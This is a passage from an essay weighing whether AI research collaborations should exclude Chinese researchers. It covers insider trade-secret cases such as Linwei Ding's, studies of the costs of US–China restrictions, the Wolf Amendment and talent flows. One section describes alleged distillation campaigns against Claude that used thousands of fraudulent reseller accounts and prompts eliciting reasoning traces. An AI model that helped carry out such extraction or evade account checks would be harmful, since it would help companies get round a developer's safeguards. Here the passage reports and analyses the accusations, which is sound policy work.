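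The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* describes a later, larger set of 253 cases up to 2021, with 384 individual defendants, but those researchers also inferred ethnicity from names. None of these studies can distinguish Chinese citizens from Americans of Chinese descent.

### Linwei Ding and other insiders

The clearest case of theft from an AI company involved an employee, Linwei Ding. Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, where he worked on the supercomputers that train its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for nearly a year. The files covered Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine.

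Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did not tell Google about either, and that prosecutors said an intern used his ID card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

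In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Justice Department called it the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison.

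The timing of Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme seems to have mattered. He wrote in it that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* (2026). But he applied late in 2023, and the judge was considering what he knew or intended when he was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

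Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating violations of Google's staff rules as crimes.

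On 19 October the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan and four other companies. It said one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The department could impose the sanctions without proving the link to a jury.

Ding's nationality fits the case for exclusion by origin, but the existing rules based on origin would not have stopped him. He had become a US permanent resident in 2021, so the deemed-export rule no longer covered him when he began copying files. He would also have passed an ownership test, because his declared employer was Google. To stop him, Google would have needed to notice that he had been uploading files for a year, that he had an undeclared company and that someone else had his identification card.

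Other insiders have stolen AI technology, if self-driving cars count. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to taking trade secrets from Apple's car project as he prepared to join the Chinese carmaker XPeng. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer who left Google's self-driving project for the American company Uber, also pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In 2020 he was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence, but President Trump later pardoned him. Both men were moving to competitors, and Ding was starting his own company. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest watching what people do as they prepare to leave.

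### The distillation accusations

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records its replies and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, in breach of that company's terms of use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, less than one percent, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer or to grade answers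 against a scoring guide, both of which produce valuable training material.

Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of ordinary customers. In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

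The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations on 8 September. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that they named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), among others, and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, since the companies could have acted for commercial reasons without any order from the state.

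China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation is not illegal and is prevalent elsewhere. But the ministry's reply does not address the charge about false accounts.

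No court has tested that charge, so how far to believe it is a matter of judgement. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, which it says the attacks justify. But it described its methods in some detail, other companies corroborated some of the findings, and three government agencies later reached similar conclusions. The accusations against the named companies are probably broadly true. They provide little evidence about other Chinese developers, and EconoTimes points out that the disclosures do not measure how common the practice is in China.

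### How the technology got out

Sorting these cases by route shows where an exclusion from research would have made a difference.

| Case | Route | Who took the material | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, at Google | Employee | Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | Trade-secret convictions stand; appeals pending |
| Zhang, at Apple | Employee | Engineer about to join a Chinese company | Guilty plea |
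| Levandowski, at Google | Employee | French-American engineer who went to Uber | Guilty plea, later a pardon |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Intrusion | Unknown hacker | Press report |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Customer account | Chinese companies | Accusation by Anthropic, partly backed by US agencies |
| Alibaba | Customer account | Chinese company | Accusation by Anthropic and US agencies |

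A hacker who broke into OpenAI read staff discussions about the company's technology, and executives believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Such intrusions may well become more common. Google's threat researchers reported in September that hackers with various motives were targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

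No known case came through a research partner or an AI safety collaboration. The closest example is from Anthropic, which says it tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Someone who poses as a security researcher to get an account is not a research partner, but the example does show that programmes giving researchers easier access will attract impostors.

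The absence of known leaks through collaborations is weak evidence that collaborations are safe. Google could search its logs for Ding's uploads, but a research partner receives material with permission and can pass it on in a conversation that leaves no record. Those who shared the material may never find out, and if they do, they may prefer not to publicise it. There have also been few chances for such a leak, because Western laboratories seldom share sensitive material with Chinese companies.

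A clean record proves little about the risk of leaks unless it covers many collaborators. By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* collaborators has leaked, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 collaborators without a leak, a rate of one in 100 remains possible. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 collaborators if someone noticed every leak, and about 30,000 if people noticed only one in ten.

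### The base-rate calculation

An organiser has to decide anyway, and a simple calculation shows which facts matter most. Let *p* be the chance that a collaborator leaks, and *H* the harm if she does. Let *q* be the share of that harm that would not have happened by another route, since a company may be able to get the same knowledge from a published paper, a hired engineer or a distilled model. Finally, let *B* be the benefit of having her in the project. Excluding her avoids an expected harm of *p* × *q* × *H* and gives up *B*, so exclusion pays when:

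*p* × *q* × *H* > *B*

Suppose that one in 1,000 excluded researchers would have leaked something, and that excluding that person prevents 30 percent of the leak's harm. Preventing the equivalent of one leak's full harm then requires excluding 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.3), or about 3,333 people. If each of them would have contributed work worth $50,000, exclusion is worthwhile only if a leak would do more than about $167 million in harm.

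All these figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The results change a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | *p* | *q* | People excluded per leak's worth of harm prevented | Harm at which exclusion pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1/1,000 | 0.3 | 3,333 | $167 million |
| Riskier group | 1/100 | 0.3 | 333 | $17 million |
| Safer group | 1/10,000 | 0.3 | 33,333 | $1.7 billion |
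| Results soon to be public | 1/1,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | $5 billion |
| Material with no substitute | 1/1,000 | 0.9 | 1,111 | $56 million |

Access matters mostly because it changes *H*, the harm a leak would do. If the partners share a draft on why chatbots flatter their users, a leak might do $100,000 of harm. Excluding a collaborator in the starting case then avoids an expected loss of $30, which does not justify giving up $50,000 of work. The result changes if she would have access to the weights of a leading model and a leak would do $10 billion of harm. Distillation cannot reproduce a model's full capabilities, as Reuters notes, so the weights have few substitutes and *q* might be 0.9. Excluding her would then avoid an expected loss of $9 million.

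At those values, when weights are at stake, the calculation favors excluding anyone whose chance of leaking is above one in 180,000. That includes researchers from other countries if they leak at a rate of one in 10,000. Origin changes the result only for a middle range of harms. If the two groups' leak rates are one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and *q* is 0.3, the calculation favors admitting both groups when the harm is below $167 million and excluding both when it is above $1.7 billion. Between those sums, it favors excluding only the group with the higher rate.

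Supporters of exclusion can reasonably reply that *B*, the benefit lost by excluding a researcher, is often much smaller than it looks. If someone from the safer group could do nearly the same work, the organiser loses only the difference between their contributions. Suppose the excluded researcher would contribute $50,000 and the replacement $49,000. Exclusion then costs $1,000 and reduces the chance of a leak by 9 in 10,000, so it is worthwhile if a leak would cause more than about $1.1 million in harm. This argument works well for a routine task that many people could do, but it fails for a researcher whose value lies in her position, such as an engineer who could persuade DeepSeek to adopt a safety method, because nobody outside DeepSeek can take her place.

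The calculation also leaves out fairness. It counts the work the project loses by excluding 3,333 people, but not the effect on their careers or standing.

### Nationality and employer

The evidence about nationality is poor. Kim's data concern names, which are a better guide to ancestry than to citizenship, and they depend on whom investigators looked at as well as on what defendants did. Ding's case shows only that a Chinese citizen at an American company can steal its secrets. No study cited in this debate compares how often Chinese citizens and other researchers in the same jobs leak. An American laboratory that excludes its Chinese staff is therefore guessing at *p*.

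The evidence about employers is better, although it covers only some of them. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If so, people at these companies used false accounts to get material their employers could not buy, and a laboratory has good reason to expect the companies to exploit anything useful their researchers learn from a collaboration. The laboratory has no such evidence about a Chinese company that makes tutoring software and has never been accused of wrongdoing.

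For an employee of a competing company, a *p* of one in 1,000 may be far too low. She is supposed to tell her employer what she learns, so she could leak information to it without being a spy or being ordered to by the state. If *p* is one in two and *q* is still 0.3, preventing a leak's worth of harm takes only about seven exclusions. But the same is true of an engineer at any competitor. For commercial harm, OpenAI would have much the same reason to keep its elicitation techniques from a researcher at Google as from one at Alibaba. The case for exclusion based on harm to national security, which might come from a foreign state using the techniques, depends on the compulsion argument.

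Judging by origin and judging by employer lead to different conclusions about the Chinese citizen at a US laboratory and the American at a Chinese company's California office. If the American works for Moonshot, the distillation evidence is a reason for caution with her but not with the Chinese citizen. Ding's case is relevant to the Chinese citizen, but Ding differed from thousands of colleagues with the same passport because he held two undeclared jobs. A laboratory that asks all its staff and partners about outside work, and checks the answers, would be looking for the actual problem at Google.

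## Does exclusion improve security, and what does it cost?

Excluding a group that leaks more than others makes people safer only if it prevents leaks. The best-known studies of American restrictions on scientific work with China track papers, citations, grants and careers rather than prevented leaks, so they provide much more evidence about the restrictions' harms than about their security benefits.

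In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) wrote that the Justice Department's programme had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, and the piece was an editorial against the programme. His claim also covers only leaks that investigators found, so it doesn't show how many leaks restrictions prevented.

### Why prevented leaks are hard to count

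No one can observe what an excluded researcher would have leaked. An organisation could compare its leaks before and after an exclusion, but leaks are probably too rare for this to work. A research consortium with 2,000 outside collaborators, of whom one in 1,000 leaks something each year, should expect two leaks a year, but by chance alone it will have none in about 14 percent of years (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). If its managers notice only half the leaks, they will see none in about 37 percent of years (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). If the consortium excluded its Chinese partners and then saw no leaks for a year, that would be very weak evidence that the exclusion had worked.

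A laboratory could learn somewhat more by slightly changing each partner's copy of a confidential document and watching whether any version turns up elsewhere. This would catch a careless partner, but not a government that used the document secretly.

Researchers therefore study proxies, mostly by a method called difference-in-differences. They compare people whom a restriction affected with similar people whom it did not, before and after it began. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, applied this method to American life scientists after the NIH investigations began in 2018. Average citations fell in both groups, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. The logarithm of the average fell by 0.96 for scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China and by 0.87 for those whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere.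 The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect:

−0.96 − (−0.87) = −0.09

Scientists with Chinese co-authors lost about 9 percent more citations than the comparison group, or an estimated 10.5 percent more after adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the investigations. China's pandemic lockdowns may have violated that assumption by disrupting joint work with China more than work with other countries. But the gap between the groups began to change in 2019, before the pandemic.

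### Whose research suffered

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison to track American scientists' grants across science and engineering. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied researchers in China, and *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studied both the United States and China.

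| Study | People affected | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with foreign co-authors, but none in China | 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers; 10.5 percent fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 who collaborated only with other countries | 17.5 percent less US federal funding a year |
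| Flynn and colleagues, US | 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | 228,139 other researchers in the US | About 8 percent fewer papers |
| Flynn and colleagues, China | 5,983 researchers in China who relied on American work | 5,994 who relied on British work | No significant change in papers |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China with strong US ties | 17,858 with strong European ties | 6 percent fewer citations; 9 percent fewer papers in top journals |

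In the United States, the life scientists published almost as much as before, but other researchers cited their work less. Part of this decline may reflect a loss of readers in China rather than worse research. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, researchers in China gave American papers a smaller share of their references, relative to British papers. Americans with Chinese co-authors probably had more Chinese readers to lose. But the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed also described obstacles to their research, such as lost funding, fewer students from China and a reluctance to start new projects with colleagues there.

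Li and colleagues' results are more relevant to AI because they include computing. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. The losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Many scientists switched topics, and those who did lost less funding on average. But switching did not protect people in the most sensitive fields, early-career scientists or scientists of Asian descent.

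Some of the people who lost out had no ties to China. Flynn and colleagues found about the same fall in output among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States who had no co-authors, grants or former addresses in China and did not cite Chinese work. Output also fell by about 5 percent among researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom probably grew up in America. The declines began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility reduced output more than formal rules did.

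If they are right, a rule about employers may also discourage people it does not cover, such as a Chinese-born US citizen at a university. Exclusions would then not account for all of the measured losses, and repealing a rule might not reverse them. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, its data end in 2019, and it infers ethnicity from names.

For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 people of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the people avoiding grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, which was the most common reason. Two-thirds worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under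 suspicion.

These percentages are probably too high. The respondents were volunteers, and Xie and colleagues ran the survey for an advocacy group that Chinese American academics set up after Gang Chen's arrest. They warn that the likely biases exaggerate the programme's effect. But according to the journal column *Pandora's Box*, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government actions had the "unintended consequences of creating a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

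### How much China lost

The two studies of researchers in China covered different groups, which may help explain why their results seem to disagree. Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in output among researchers who often cited American papers, which anyone can still read. Aghion and colleagues found fewer citations and fewer papers in top journals among researchers who wrote papers with Americans, and a lost co-author is harder to replace. Aghion and colleagues' data also run to 2021, and the effect seems to have grown with time.

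According to Aghion and colleagues, the most-cited third of China's researchers lost far more citations than the rest. Researchers whose American partners had usually led the joint work also lost more than those whose partners had played supporting roles.

The national total is much less certain. In the group they studied, Aghion and colleagues estimate a loss of 355 top-journal papers a year, or about 1 percent of China's output of such papers in 2017. They also extrapolate to the whole country. The American share of authorship on China's top-journal papers fell by five percentage points between 2017 and 2021. In the sample, the total loss was about four times the direct loss of American authorship, so they multiply:

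5 × 4 = 20 percent

The 20 percent figure assumes that every Chinese researcher lost as much from each missing American as those in the sample did. But the sample consists of people who depended heavily on Americans, and others may have managed more easily without them. The figure is therefore more speculative than the 6 percent fall in citations, which comes from a direct comparison.

### Does a slower rival count as a security gain?

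Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead could treat China's losses as a benefit. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, acknowledges that reducing Chinese access to advanced American research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider effects. Aghion and colleagues think China probably lost more than the United States, since 146,000 Chinese researchers had American collaborators in 2018, while only 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. They still conclude that the policy "produced no winners", but suggest elsewhere that Europe may have benefited.

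Both views can be right. Suppose that the United States and China each make 100 useful discoveries a year, and that a restriction prevents five of the American discoveries and eight of the Chinese ones. The United States now leads by three, but the world has lost 13 discoveries. An American official might reasonably care only about the lead if the research is on missile guidance, but if it is on a cancer treatment, patients in both countries care about the total.

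Chinese AI safety research often benefits Americans too, as a Chinese cancer treatment would, because an unsafe Chinese agent can harm Americans. Slowing the engineers who make a Chinese company's agents more capable could improve security, but excluding everyone at the company also slows those who make the agents safer. Papers and citations are poor measures of what a military or a company can do, so even a large fall in them would not prove that China had become less dangerous.

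### The Wolf Amendment

Supporters and critics of exclusion both point to NASA, which has worked under a strict rule, the Wolf Amendment, for 15 years. Congress passed it in April 2011 as part of a spending law and had reaffirmed it every year since, according to Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021). It forbids NASA and the White House science office to spend money on working "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company", as quoted in the space news outlet Payload. The ban therefore applies to companies because of who owns them, as well as to the Chinese government.

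The amendment leaves some room for cooperation. It covers only bilateral work, and according to The Aerospace Corporation (2025), it allowed exceptions if officials certified that an activity posed no risk of technology transfer. In early 2021, for example, NASA and China exchanged data on their spacecraft's orbits around Mars to avoid a collision. But according to The Space Review, the amendment has chilled nearly all potential cooperation between NASA and China.

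Officials also over-complied, as IEEE and NeurIPS did later. In 2013, Chinese scientists learned they could not attend a conference at a NASA centre on planets outside the solar system. The organisers reversed the decision and blamed a misunderstanding (*Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*, Physics Today, 2013).

China's space programme has meanwhile done very well. It landed a probe on the far side of the Moon in 2019 and a rover on Mars in 2021, and finished its own space station in 2022. In June 2024 the Chang'e-6 mission returned the first samples from the Moon's far side. *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats* (Hu and Tang, 2024) argues that the American law cannot hold back China's space programme, and that American scientists who wanted to study the samples faced a dilemma because cooperating with China was illegal. The article appeared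 in the newspaper of China's science ministry and overstated the ban. In April 2025 China agreed to lend samples from an earlier mission to two American universities, Brown and Stony Brook.

China's success does not show that the amendment failed. China might have built its space station years earlier with NASA's help. The amendment was also meant to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, and China could have built the station without any leak from NASA.

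The absence of a known leak also does not show that the amendment worked. Before 2011, American export rules already kept most satellite technology from China, and China had never been a partner in the International Space Station, so the amendment may have added little protection. It may even have spurred China to build more for itself, as critics argue in The Space Review, though it cannot have been China's original reason for doing so. In 1992, the Chinese government had already approved its crewed programme, with a space station as the eventual goal.

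Judging the rule would require knowing which technology China wanted from NASA in 2011, whether it got that technology another way, and how long that took. Most of this evidence would be secret, and much of it would be in Chinese archives.

### AI researchers who leave or never come

Exclusion may also drive a skilled researcher to a rival country, which can help the rival more than a leaked document would. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected him of communist ties. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missile programme. Scientists of his importance are rare, but his case shows that losing one person can do a country great harm.

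American AI research depends heavily on people from China. MacroPolo's figure of 38 percent, cited earlier, covers only researchers at American institutions. Among NeurIPS authors worldwide, MacroPolo put the share with first degrees from China at 47 percent in 2022, up from 29 percent in 2019. Over the same period, the share of all NeurIPS authors working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. These figures are now four years old, and some of the change reflects better universities and jobs in China, which would have drawn people back even without American restrictions.

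Chinese researchers already established in America mostly stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. Xie and colleagues found that the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China had been rising since well before the China Initiative and rose faster in most fields after 2018, but the number who left was still very small compared with the number who stayed.

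The effect on students may be larger. Flynn and colleagues estimate that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, which amounts to about 5,760 fewer students from China by 2019. The fall was steepest among graduates of the best universities. Most seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, such as Australia or Canada, rather than to China, where the share enrolling did not rise. The estimate comes from CVs that researchers chose to post online, and covers all of science and engineering.

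Individual departures are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues give the example of Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who announced in 2019 that he would return to China and now runs an AI institute at Peking University. In a popular article on Chinese social media, another person thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending him home, but that was not Zhu's own account of why he left.

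Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025, and attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversary. He did not return to China, so Anthropic lost a researcher but the move did not help a Chinese company. We can't tell from one resignation how many colleagues felt the same way, or how many approved of the company's position. But a company that publicly explains why it excludes Chinese firms should expect its own Chinese staff to read the explanation, and it may affect whether they stay.

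### Other partners

Chinese researchers who lose an American partner can look for another partner. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), a study of joint papers among China, the United States and the European Union, describes researchers who responded to tensions by looking for collaborators at home or in other countries. This is substitution, which means getting by another route what an exclusion was meant to withhold.

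*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019 and concludes that restrictions "are having an effect". The restrictions were designed to reduce collaboration, but the decline does not show that China obtained less of what they were meant to protect. The article also reports that Chinese researchers have built stronger ties with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

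Aghion and colleagues offer a better test of substitution because they measured how good the new partners were. Chinese researchers who had depended on Americans found new co-authors about as often as the comparison group did. But their co-authors' average H-index, a measure based on how many well-cited papers a person has written, fell and had not recovered by 2021, so the new partners did not fully replace the old ones.

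That may well have been an experienced colleague's judgement about which problems to work on and how to solve them. Losing that judgement would slow a research programme, but this differs from losing access to a secret. A ban on joint papers does little to stop a company from seeking secrets through hiring or distillation.

Chinese companies may also need foreign training less than they once did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. American universities could not have slowed those researchers by refusing to work with them, although the researchers may have learned a great deal from published American work.

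### Losing sight of a rival's work

Researchers who work together also learn what the other side is trying to do and what it finds difficult. A government that ends the collaboration loses much of that information and has to rely more on published papers and spies.

American scientists rarely cited Chinese papers even before the tensions grew. In the publications from 2011 to 2019 that Flynn and colleagues studied, less than 2 percent of the references in American and British papers were to work produced in China. That share did not change significantly in American papers after 2016, but ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States began to cite Chinese work less. They are the most likely to read a technical report in Chinese, or to know someone who can explain it, so American laboratories may lose more from their caution than the small overall change suggests.

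China may also be turning inward for its own reasons. The Quincy Institute notes that China's last two five-year plans lack the separate section on international scientific cooperation that the 2016 plan had, but warns that the omission does not mean cooperation has become unimportant. If fewer Chinese researchers publish abroad, foreigners will find it harder to follow their work, whatever the US government decides.

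In AI safety, the information lost by excluding researchers could include warnings about a model. Americans can test a Chinese company's open-weight model only after its release. A researcher there might have mentioned months earlier that the model behaved strangely in tests, or that nobody had tested it for knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Few employees would be free to tell foreigners such things, however, so this benefit of collaboration is easy to exaggerate.

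### What defenders can reply

Research on the costs of exclusion is mostly about open science, and the most detailed study of American scientists covers only biomedicine, so the findings may not apply to AI work inside companies. The cost to AI safety could be smaller than in medicine, because a cancer researcher who loses a Chinese co-author may lose access to patients and samples, while a team that studies deception in language models may need only computers and a model. However, Li and colleagues have found the heaviest losses in fields that include computing, which weakens this argument. AI safety could also suffer more than medicine, because the benefit of including a company's researcher depends partly on whether the company then adopts the method, which none of these studies measures.

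Defenders can also argue that restrictions deter wrongdoing that nobody records. A scientist thinking of selling her laboratory's data may have changed her mind after reading about an arrest. Such deterrence is plausible, and it would not show up in a count of papers. But fear also deters honest people, as the survey by Xie and colleagues suggests. To show that the deterrence was worth this harm, defenders would need some evidence that offenders reacted more strongly than everyone else. If universities found fewer undisclosed foreign appointments in random audits after the investigations, for instance, that would be evidence of a benefit.

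Their best reply is that the losses in these studies are mostly a few percent of somebody's papers or citations, while by the earlier calculation even a very small chance of losing a leading model's weights can justify keeping someone out. None of these studies counts against restricting access to weights. But the losses that Jia, Li and their colleagues measured came from pressure on tens of thousands of scientists, nearly all of whom had no access to anything comparable.
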